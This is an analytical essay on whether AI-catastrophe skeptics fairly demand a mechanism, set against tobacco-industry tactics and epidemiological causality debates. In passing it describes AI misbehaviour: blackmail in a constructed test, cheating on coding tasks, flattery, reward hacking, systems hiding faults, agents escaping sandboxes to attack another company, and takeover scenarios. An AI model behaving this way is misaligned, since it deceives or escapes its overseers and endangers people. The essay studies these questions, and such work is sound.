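Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, came closest. In May 2023 he said on the podcast EconTalk that he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how AI is supposed to end the world, and that nobody had produced one in about 20 years of serious discussion. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum page about a prediction market on whether he would ever be satisfied, quotes him at length. He said that COVID and climate change do have models,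 and that people can judge their assumptions and then test their results against data. He said he didn't think any idea should be dismissed, and that he was inviting the worriers to join "the discourse of science".

Two months earlier, Cowen had quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI build long chains of abstract reasoning out of "one dubious assumption after another". In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Cowen called Pinker harsh but said his own view was "not far from his". He also disliked elaborate arguments about policy, writing in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that no "many-step abstract arguments" would change the fact that other countries and open-source developers were building AI too. A mathematical model would help expose dubious assumptions, because its builder has to write down every assumption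 where critics can find it.

Unlike the tobacco industry, Cowen gave examples of what would satisfy him. Clarence Cook Little asked for experimental proof but never described an experiment that anyone could perform. Cowen also treated climate science as the standard to meet, whereas the Global Climate Coalition's allies had attacked climate models.

But climate science would have failed his test for years. When Charney's group estimated in 1979 how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, nobody could compare the estimate with observed warming, because scientists had not yet detected any that they could attribute to people. They could test only parts of the calculation, such as how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs. Anyone who insisted on testing the whole model would have waited at least until the 1990s. If testing the parts was good enough for climate science in 1979, it should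 also be good enough for AI, provided the parts do as well in their tests as the physics of carbon dioxide did.

Cowen's reasons were partly political. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he reproduced the episode's description of his views, which says the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. Someone who expects regulation to do great damage will want better evidence before accepting it. Two people who agree completely about the evidence for the risk could still disagree about how much damage regulation would do.

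### Ground sloths and alien starships

One reader replied to Cowen with a thought experiment set 10 million years ago. Somebody warns that the descendants of chimpanzees may one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths, and a skeptic asks for a mathematical model to test against data. The two animals live on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight, and there is no rising trend of apes killing sloths to extrapolate. The person giving the warning would have to tell speculative stories in which apes invent weapons, which Cowen would presumably not accept as a model. Yet the warning would have been right, since humans later spread to the Americas and most ground sloths died out.

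The ape example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a danger without a model must be imaginary, but it doesn't help us decide which stories to believe. The reader chose the apes knowing how things turned out, whereas someone 10 million years ago could have told equally speculative stories about the descendants of parrots or otters, and those would have been wrong.

In an earlier post, Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that extinction is a distant possibility "just like every other future". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, had already attacked that post in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain,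 everything will be fine.

Alexander considered two better arguments that Cowen might have meant. The first was that inventions almost never kill everybody, so the chance that AI will must be very low unless somebody gives strong reasons to think it is higher. Alexander answered that the result depends on what one counts. About a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture have not wiped out humanity, which suggests a chance near zero, but by his count a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a chance near 100 percent. The second argument was that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures and so has a 1 percent chance. In reply, Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, but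 thinking of more harmless reasons for their visit would not make the ship any less dangerous.

Alexander also considered whether Cowen wanted people to treat anything unproven as false. Early in 2020, he recalled, doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread from person to person. There was no evidence because nobody had yet studied the question, but people took the doctors' statement as a reason not to take precautions.

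Alexander is right that uncertainty is no reason to feel safe. But he also said that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance, and this rule has the same defect as counting futures. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have to give a 50 percent chance each to extinction, a collapse that leaves survivors, and lasting prosperity, which adds up to 150 percent. Ignorance alone cannot justify any probability, so Alexander's own estimate has to rest on the argument about AI itself.

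Charney's group also treated uncertainty as a poor reason for comfort, but it had better grounds than people who do the same with AI. Physics limited the group's estimate to between 1.5 and 4.5°C, so even the low end meant noticeable warming. The possible outcomes of AI range from no catastrophe to extinction, and nothing comparable to that physics rules out the low end.

According to the host of a Cato Institute podcast, Cowen signed a statement in 2026 with hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures. The signatories agreed that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that it could bring great wealth and large-scale job losses, and that economists and policymakers must act now to understand its economic effects and build "guardrails". Cowen therefore accepts that very capable AI may arrive soon, which the argument for catastrophe also requires. But the statement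 is about the economy, and signing it doesn't mean he has found the model he asked for or changed his mind about extinction.

The podcast's guest, the economist John Cochrane, thought even this statement went too far. He saw no sign of the predicted effects in the productivity and unemployment figures, and said of job losses, "You have to wait and see." The foreword to Charney's report warned against a wait-and-see policy on warming. But governments can help people after they lose their jobs, so waiting is much safer with job losses than with warming that the oceans delay, or with a catastrophe that nobody survives.

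### A theory that could turn out wrong

The most detailed criticism is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if developers train AI with anything like current methods, its preferences will be very different from people's, and that once it is powerful enough it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to have children but also left them with a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted.

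Barnett and his co-authors want the claim that a hostile superintelligence is coming to follow from a theory that has evidence behind it, which means that the theory should also make predictions about the weaker systems that exist now. They say it would be unreasonable to demand to see such a superintelligence before believing in one. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what superintelligence will do, because nobody can find out that it is wrong until it is too late to matter. Their demand is much easier to meet than the tobacco industry's, and the evidence they want is of the right kind, like the tested chemistry behind the warning about braziers.

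Barnett and colleagues then look for such evidence in the book and its online appendix. The chapter on why AI will have the wrong aims contains a dialogue between two aliens and stories about an invented company, but almost no research on real systems. The appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail in a constructed test, cheating on programming tasks, flattery, and the chatbot Grok's praise of Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares say a theory of "alien drives" predicts this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was a person. They argue that the list therefore fits a theory of human drives better, and that the behaviour is rare.

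The two sides also disagree about how much an AI system's good behaviour shows about the system. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers trained chatbots until they sounded friendly, so a friendly answer reveals little about what the system is like inside. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could explain away anyone's behaviour this way. A co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but that is implausible without some specific reason to suspect it.

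If a system would sound friendly whether or not it had dangerous aims, the likelihood ratio of its friendliness is close to one, and the friendliness should hardly change anyone's mind. The colleague is different because people know a great deal about office workers, including that very few of them are poisoners. Nobody has that kind of background knowledge about advanced AI. But millions of people use these systems every day in situations their developers never tested, and consistent good behaviour in those situations is better evidence than a polite answer to a familiar question, though it is mainly evidence about systems as capable as those now in use.

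Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they think it is more like a child's learning than like evolution. A child who grows up where everyone thinks charging interest on a loan is immoral will very probably think so too. A commenter on their essay pointed out that developers do not choose those connections one by one. They write a fairly simple rule for scoring the system and let the rule adjust the connections, much as a genome sets the rules by which a brain develops. So developers can change every connection but have little detailed control over what each one does.

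Finally, Barnett and colleagues argue that engineers made cars and planes safe by building them, watching what went wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares say this won't work with superintelligence because people will get only one try. Barnett and colleagues instead expect many intermediate stages, with AI systems that can resist control in some circumstances but couldn't take over the world. They compare these systems to Microsoft, which no one can simply switch off but which can't wipe out humanity. They add that OpenAI's models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them.

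### The best reply

One of the best points readers made in reply to the essay by Barnett and colleagues is that the danger doesn't depend on an AI having alien aims. A single human with superhuman intelligence would also be dangerous, because people want different things and many of them want power for themselves. Showing that blackmail is a human habit therefore doesn't make it less worrying in a system that is more capable than its supervisors. This is a strong objection to the essay as an argument that AI is safe, though Barnett and colleagues were arguing against Yudkowsky and Soares, who do say that the aims will be alien.

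Second, some dangerous behaviour should not appear until systems are capable enough to carry it out. A system that cannot plan a deception will not attempt one, so its honesty is weak evidence that its successors will be honest. Researchers can try to bring out the behaviour early with constructed tests, but skeptics often dismiss these as artificial. The reader who made this argument had reason to be frustrated, because someone who sees no harm in ordinary use and also rejects constructed tests has left no evidence that could count. The Tobacco Institute treated Auerbach's experiments on dogs in much the same way. Barnett and colleagues do not go that far. They call cheating and flattery "certainly concerning" and think the most plausible future risks are those that have appeared in existing systems.

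The theory's central idea also made one successful prediction about earlier systems. Another reader described a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for moving towards the target but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward repeatedly. The reader told the story to show that Yudkowsky deserves no credit for foreseeing such behaviour, because specialists already knew about it. That is a fair point about Yudkowsky's record, but it does not affect whether the idea is true. For decades, trained systems have exploited differences between what their designers rewarded and what the designers wanted.

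Both sides accept this, though, so it cannot settle the argument. A prediction on which they differ would be more useful. If Barnett and colleagues are right, developers should keep finding faults in time as systems become more capable, and their repairs should hold. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, more capable systems should increasingly hide their faults, and repairs that worked on weak systems should fail on strong ones. Researchers can look for both patterns before anyone builds a superintelligence, so the other side can meet the demand in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* and should try to.

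### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not ask for a mechanism either. They object to probability estimates of AI catastrophe because there is no past data against which to calibrate them. A forecaster is well calibrated if things happen about as often as she says they will. If she gives a 30 percent chance of rain on 100 different days, it should rain on about 30 of them. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened and nobody would be left to check them if it did.

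In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and journalist Harford (2026) reaches a similar view, drawing on the work of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. Tetlock makes forecasters define exactly what they are predicting, then sets a deadline and waits. Harford notes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

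Tetlock is now involved in a project that tries to get around the problem by having AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Losses of that size may well occur, so people can check those forecasts, which may help them judge the forecasts of larger disasters. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Their estimate for extinction must be lower, since extinction would kill those billion people too. But forecasters who are accurate about small accidents may not be accurate about a takeover, which would have different causes.

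If no one can calibrate these probabilities, that counts against low estimates as much as high ones. One person who replied to the Mechanize essay put the chance of a single being dominating all others within ten years at less than 0.001 percent, and admitted this was a guess. A skeptic who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can refuse to give a number, but can't then say the danger is too small to matter. Their objection is a reason not to base a policy on the difference between 5 percent and 15 percent, but it doesn't settle whether to take precautions.

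Bets on extinction do little to solve this problem, even though people think harder when they have money at stake. The same commenter tried to arrange one with somebody more worried about AI. Because a person who correctly bets on extinction cannot collect, the skeptic would pay $1,000 immediately, and the worrier would repay a larger sum around 2035 if money still mattered. The skeptic could have invested the $1,000 instead, and at 7.5 percent a year it would grow to 1.92 times as much in nine years. He also thought there was only a 75 percent chance that a stranger would pay him back, so he needed at least 2.56 times his money. That figure depends on interest and trust, and is almost no evidence of how likely extinction is.

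A few people who worry about AI have tried to say in advance what would count against their view. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that fellow members of the forum LessWrong seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation feels basically the same in 2028. He suspected they would otherwise keep saying the decisive moment was close. He admitted he couldn't define "basically the same", which matters because AI has improved a great deal since he wrote. But he set his own side a rough deadline, which the tobacco companies never did for theirs.

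### Casado and marginal risk

The investor Martin Casado makes a more practical demand. He wants governments to wait to regulate AI until they understand its marginal risk. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 amateur criminals can break into a company's network with ordinary software, and 50 can do it with an AI model. The marginal risk is the extra 30, and a regulator who blamed AI for all 50 would be exaggerating. Researchers can measure this difference by giving some people access to the model and others only a search engine, so Casado's demand is reasonable for crimes that people commit with AI's help.

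Measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds over older computers, is less useful for loss of control. Ordinary software does not form its own plans or try to stop its operators from switching it off, so its risk of this kind is close to zero and nearly all of the risk from AI is marginal. A government would still have to find out how large that risk is, and would face all the same difficulties with theory and probability. Waiting for a measured difference between AI and older computers would mean waiting for at least some attempts at takeover.

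### What Pinker asks for and what Alexander offers

In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he described such debates as a spectator sport that reduces a complex issue to a choice between two sides. He said that any bet between them should be on verifiable predictions rather than an audience's vote. He also stood by his view that most of the catastrophe scenarios are preposterous, starting with the old story of an AI that turns human bodies into paperclips.

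One of his arguments is that people who fear superintelligence mistakenly treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to machines and ends in omniscience. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. If he is right, even a very intelligent AI would have to run tests to develop a perfect weapon. Those tests would take time, and people might notice them.

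Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied by citing Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 the two had been in a long dispute over GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker doubted it. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". Later models could do much harder things. Alexander also argues that intelligence behaves like a single quantity in practice, because the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training in each. He adds that nobody has a good reason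 to expect progress to stop just before AI reaches human level.

Pinker wanted verifiable predictions like these, and he lost. They are good evidence that he underestimated how quickly AI would improve. But a system can be excellent at sonnets and forecasting without having aims of its own, and the trend does not show how long an AI would need to learn by experiment what a takeover requires. The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 supports one step in the argument for catastrophe much more than the others.

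The 2022 dispute also gives a reason not to treat these as one question. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that both Pinker and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Yet Hofstadter said he was terrified of how powerful such systems might become.

Pinker returned to the subject that November in a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and then hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker notes that 2027, which the authors had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away. This is slightly unfair, because the killing in the scenario comes three years later and the authors' median dates were later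 than 2027. People could live through 2027 safely and learn something about the authors' timing without learning whether the ending is plausible.

Pinker's complaint is nearly the opposite of the one from Mechanize, where Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares predict too little about the years before the catastrophe. Pinker ridicules a forecast that describes those years in great detail. Both complaints can be fair, since they concern different authors, but anyone warning about AI has to choose between a general argument that is hard to test and a detailed story that is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Climate scientists largely avoided this choice because they could use physics to predict a range of temperatures.

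The essay also attacks the probabilities. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary of the exchange, quotes Pinker's description of them as "moods with decimal points", a ruder version of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. Robbins also identifies a disagreement that evidence could help settle. Pinker argues that AI depends on people to make its chips and generate its electricity, so it could not easily do without them. Alexander expects people to hand over that control themselves. Anyone can track how many factories and power stations run without human staff, which would be a better subject for a bet than extinction.

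Robbins writes that both men think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. If so, Pinker has little in common with the tobacco executives who denied that their product did any harm and opposed rules that would have reduced its sales.

### Skeptics who reject the danger outright

Some well-known skeptics do not ask for further evidence, because they think they already know enough. The machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan told the newspaper *Libération* that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he says that society sometimes needs to discuss far-fetched things, but that it is very harmful when such talk dominates. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies for years, argued similarly in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), after Jacob Coxon warned of extinction.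 Marcus thinks that AI is already doing harm and that talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. But he also defended Coxon against false stories about his career, and a tobacco executive would be unlikely to have done the same for Wynder.

Yann LeCun goes furthest. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked and got out because their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were leaky and "horribly designed". He also said that many people in AI safety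 have an agenda, and he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

LeCun thus offers a rival explanation of the evidence, as Fisher did with his gene, and others can examine it. The experts on the United Nations panel disagreed with part of it, since they found that the agents had a misaligned goal as well as an environment that let them pursue it. The two accounts may be closer than they sound. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to complete its task is following its instructions in a way their writers never intended, and the argument for AI catastrophe starts from that gap between instructions and intentions. LeCun's criticism of the sandboxes is also a poor reason to be unconcerned. If leading companies cannot contain today's agents because they don't understand security well enough, they will need to improve a good deal before they build more capable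 ones. Calling the incidents preventable doesn't help much either, since nearly every lung cancer caused by smoking was also preventable.

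## When it is reasonable to ask for a mechanism

Tobacco's defenders and some AI risk skeptics have asked almost the same question: how, exactly, would this cause harm? Whether they were making the same demand depends on what other evidence each group had. Doctors and philosophers have argued for decades about how much a missing mechanism should count against a causal claim, and they often discuss smoking as an example.

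### Hill's lecture

In January 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, who had run the London hospital study of smoking with Richard Doll, addressed the Royal Society of Medicine's new section on work-related diseases. He asked when a doctor who sees that two things go together may conclude that one causes the other. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) listed nine things to consider but made none of them compulsory. One was biological plausibility, which he said would help but was "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because what seems plausible depends on how much biology is known at the time.

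Austin Bradford Hill quoted a prize-winning nineteenth-century essayist on the fallacies of statistics. As an example of an absurd association, the essayist imagined a traveller who caught typhus on an emigrant ship and attributed the disease to vermin on the passengers' bodies. Lice do spread typhus, but the essayist mocked the idea because the biology of his day gave him no reason to believe it.

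Hill's best example was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national death rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with a fraction of one. All the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. The refinery had changed some of its methods in 1923, and no man who started after that year developed nasal cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, and until shortly before he spoke, animal experiments had offered no clue. Hill doubted that anyone in his audience would hesitate to call this proof of a grave hazard.

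Hill thought that the changes pathologists had found in smokers' airways, and the carcinogens chemists had found in smoke, greatly strengthened the case against cigarettes. But the lack of such evidence could not invalidate what doctors had observed in people. Arsenic, for example, causes skin cancer in humans, but nobody had ever managed to produce that cancer with it in another animal. Hill had little patience with the "armchair critic" who, unlike Ronald Fisher, says that some confounder may exist without naming one.

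Some researchers read Hill as more demanding. *Protocol*, a 2025 plan for a review of research on face masks, cites his trial of the drug streptomycin against tuberculosis. The results were good, but Hill did not conclude from them that the drug worked, because the bacteria could become resistant to it. But he was relying on a mechanism that scientists had already found, which is quite different from discounting a result because nobody has found a mechanism.

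Hill also thought that how strong the evidence must be depends on what people mean to do with it. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since a mistake would do little harm. Fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, but this did not mean "crossing every 't', and swords with every critic, before we act."

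### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The best-known modern defence of the demand for mechanism comes from the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, who argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism links them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other, because a confounder can produce a correlation and a real mechanism can have an effect too small to notice.

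Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in nineteenth-century Vienna, argued that medical students with dirty hands were giving women childbed fever, and that disinfecting the students' hands would save lives. Many of his colleagues rejected this until germ theory supplied a mechanism.

The philosopher Alex Broadbent draws the opposite lesson from the same story in *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011). He argues that if Russo and Williamson are only describing how doctors behaved, their description doesn't show how doctors should behave. If they are giving advice, it has the startling consequence that, had germ theory never come along, people today would be right to dismiss Semmelweis, however much evidence there was that disinfecting hands works. Semmelweis was wrong about the mechanism, which he thought was decaying animal matter entering the blood, but his advice about hands was right.

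Broadbent agrees that if smoking causes cancer, it must do so through some mechanism. But people can know that a mechanism exists without knowing what it is. The Turks have known for centuries that adding water to the spirit raki turns it cloudy, though few could have explained why. He calls the discovery of mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method" for deciding what causes what.

He adds that every mechanism consists of smaller causal steps, and that by the same rule each of these would need its own mechanism. Either scientists eventually reach a step that has no further mechanism, and the rule leaves that step and everything that depends on it unproven, or they never finish. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021), in *Turtles all the way down*, notice a milder form of the same habit among medical researchers, many of whom write at length about a possible mechanism for their findings as if this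 made the work better. *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality*, a commentary from the same year, argues that a plausible mechanism is a reason to believe that one thing causes another, but can't show that a study of the two was well conducted.

Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, has pointed out that plausible mechanisms often mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs ought to have saved lives, but a large trial found that patients who took them died more often. Howick accepts reasoning from mechanisms as evidence when the chain of inference has no gaps and allows for the body's complexity, though few chains meet that standard.

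These views can be applied to what scientists knew about smoking in 1955.

| View | What is enough to establish a cause | Smoking in 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | No other explanation fits the facts as well | Established, or close to it |
| Russo and Williamson, read strictly | Correlation, and a mechanism known in detail | Not established for decades |
| Russo and Williamson, read loosely | Correlation, and good evidence that some mechanism exists | Arguably established, since tar caused tumours in mice |
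| Broadbent | Strong evidence of a causal link | Established, and a reason to look for the mechanism |
| Howick | An effect too large for any plausible confounder | Established, or close to it |

Only the strictest of these readings supports the tobacco companies, and it supports only their claim that the case was not yet proven. It is also uncharitable, because Russo and Williamson ask for evidence that a mechanism exists, not evidence of every step in it.

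Like the Surgeon General's criteria, all of these views start from something people have observed. But Hill mentioned a case that is closer to AI. At the start of his lecture, he accepted that a chemical known to poison people can be suspected of harming factory workers before anyone has counted the sick. How well founded that suspicion is depends on the toxicology.

### What a missing mechanism does to the odds

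A calculation with invented numbers shows why a request for a mechanism can be weak in one dispute and strong in another. Suppose that in 1950 a doctor puts the odds that cigarettes cause lung cancer at 1 to 100. Over the next few years, studies produce results that are 10,000 times as probable if cigarettes cause lung cancer as if they don't. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 100 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent.

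A tobacco company then points out that nobody knows the mechanism. There would be none to find if cigarettes were harmless, but scientists who hardly understood how any cancer begins could also easily have missed a real one. Suppose they would have had an even chance of finding it by then, which is generous to the company. Failing to find a mechanism is then half as likely if cigarettes cause cancer as if they don't, so the odds that they do fall from 100:1 to 50:1. The doctor is still 98 percent sure. To bring the odds down to even, the company would have to show that scientists would have had a 99 percent chance of finding the mechanism if it existed, which nobody could have shown in 1955.

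*The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* treats plausibility as a prior belief that researchers can weigh against the association they observe. A strong enough association outweighs a good deal of uncertainty about its mechanism.

The evidence about AI is different, because people on both sides would have expected no catastrophe so far. Suppose the chance of getting this far without a catastrophe was 98 percent if the argument for AI risk is right and 100 percent if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98, which changes odds of 1 to 4 that the argument is right to about 1 to 4.1, and odds of 1 to 100 to about 1 to 102. People therefore end up close to the odds they started with, which they based on the theory, so the conclusion depends mostly on how good the theory is. Smaller failures of control matter too, but working out what they imply about much more capable systems also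 requires a theory.

Asking how smoking causes cancer is a different demand from asking how AI would take control, even when people use the same words. The 50-to-1 case against smoking did not depend on the answer. The claim that AI would take control rests mainly on an account of how it would do so, and people who make the claim should expect to give that account.

Climate science in 1979 also rested mainly on theory. Asking for the mechanism would have been fair, and Charney's group could have explained it immediately.

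A critic can reasonably ask for a mechanism and still draw the wrong conclusion from a flawed answer. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the theory of AI catastrophe is right. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is right and at 1 percent if it is wrong, since people may lose control of AI in some way that nobody has thought of. Her overall estimate is 10.8 percent. A critic then finds a serious gap in the theory, and she halves her confidence in it. Her estimate drops to 5.9 percent. Even if the critic refuted the theory completely, her estimate would still be 1 percent. To lower it further, he would have to give her a reason to think that very capable AI will be safe, which refuting the theory doesn't do.

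### Judging a demand without guessing at motives

Whether skepticism is politicized, in Baum's sense, depends on the skeptic's goal, which outsiders rarely know. They can more easily examine the demand for a mechanism itself by asking four questions.

1. Did the person say in advance what evidence would be enough?
2. Could anyone supply that evidence before the harm occurs?
3. Did the person's position change when somebody supplied it?
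4. Does the person ask as much of claims that the thing is safe?

The tobacco companies met none of these conditions. Clarence Cook Little never described an experiment that anyone could perform, and the companies did not change their position after the experiments on dogs and the p53 study. In their 1954 advertisement, they also told smokers that they believed cigarettes were not injurious to health, without offering any experimental proof.

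A person can fail one of these tests honestly. For example, a scientist may notice a real flaw in an experiment only after reading the results. But objections raised after the results are known deserve more suspicion, and so do explanations. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth, who argue that a relationship predicted beforehand is much more convincing than one explained in hindsight, because a plausible story is easy to find once the result is known. The same caution applies to people who warn about AI and then find that each new incident fits their theory.

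AI risk skeptics do better on these tests than the tobacco companies did, but some do better than others. Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize pass the first two, because they ask for a theory that makes predictions about existing systems. Tyler Cowen passes the first, but he passes the second only if he would accept tests of a model's parts. When the risk is extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor's request for past data fails the second test. Their objection passes the fourth, because it rules out confident low estimates as well as high ones.

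Yann LeCun does worst on the fourth. His "zero concerns" are justified only if better sandboxes would contain far more capable systems, which he has not shown.

The third test can only be applied if somebody has tried to supply what a skeptic asked for.

### Models of AI catastrophe

The most ambitious attempt began before Cowen's challenge. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements in the debate and how they depend on one another, from the ways of building very capable AI to the ways of losing control of it. The following year, members of the project turned part of the debate into a numerical model that anyone could run in a web browser. Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) describe the model in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*.

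The program is based on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which divides the argument for catastrophic risk from AI into six steps. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and that understands its situation. Second, people have strong incentives to build it. Third, building a version with the intended aims turns out to be much harder than building one that merely looks good enough to use. Fourth, some of the faulty systems seek power over people in damaging ways. Fifth, the problem grows until humanity has lost control altogether. Sixth, that loss is a catastrophe. The user enters a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones hold, and the program multiplies them.

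The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had asked several researchers to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the chance of catastrophe themselves. Their median estimate was 9.15 percent, but the estimates varied widely. One curve that the team fitted to the answers implies that half of such experts would put the chance below 1 percent and a tenth would put it above 15 percent. A few reviewers gave no estimate because they did not accept the six steps. Martin and colleagues admit that a decision based on an average of such numbers would be hard to defend, and they note that two weather forecasters seldom give a 15 percent and an 80 percent chance of the same rain.

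People who tried the model at a workshop also found problems with its steps. The fourth step sets a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage, which fits a violent takeover but not a quiet one in which a system gains control legally. The third step does not specify whether other AI systems with the right aims would exist by then, which might help people defend themselves.

One commenter thought the MTAIR model plausibly met Cowen's demand, and drew a reasonable comparison with nuclear war. Physicists can calculate what a nuclear weapon does, but people rely on expert judgement and war games to assess whether a government will decide to build one, and no one complains that nuclear war has no model. Still, the climate models Cowen had in mind calculate how much the Earth will warm, which is the point in dispute, whereas users of the MTAIR model type in the numbers for the disputed steps themselves.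 The model is useful for finding out where two people disagree, but it can't show which of them is right.

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a blog post written about a year after Cowen's remarks, comes closer to what he literally asked for. It starts from a textbook economy in which people trade goods they already own. Everyone prefers more of every good, and prices settle where supply equals demand. One trader is a superintelligent AI, which can also kill everybody else before trading begins and take what they own. The theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI does so, and that no other equilibrium leaves it better off.

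The proof takes a few lines. An AI that takes everything has at least as much of each good as it could get by trading, and it wants nothing except goods. The author concedes that adding the option to kill "feels almost like cheating", and that the model does not show an AI would have the power to do it. A reader pointed out that the model also leaves out production, and that an AI might do better by keeping people alive to make things for it.

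But the largest assumption is that the AI cares only about goods. The theorem also holds for a human trader who has the same option and cares only about goods. Most people would not kill everyone else to take their belongings, because they care about other things too. Whether AI systems will also care about other things is most of what the two sides disagree about.

The post concludes that people who think the risk is minimal should also meet Cowen's demand and show their models, so that others can examine the assumptions. This is a fair request by the fourth test.

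### Theorems about power

Other researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would tend to seek power whatever their goals. Money, electricity and staying switched on are useful for nearly any purpose, so a wide range of systems might pursue them. Alexander Turner and four colleagues published the best-known theorems of this kind in 2021, two years before Cowen said that nobody had produced a model. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2026), explains the theorems in detail and argues that they don't show what people fear.

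In Turner's model an agent moves among a finite number of states, such as rooms in a building, and each state pays a reward. The power of a state *s* is:

((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now. *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, with later rewards discounted by γ. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. The average covers all the sets of rewards the agent might have. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Roughly, a state has power if an agent starting there could expect to do well on average across the goals it might have.

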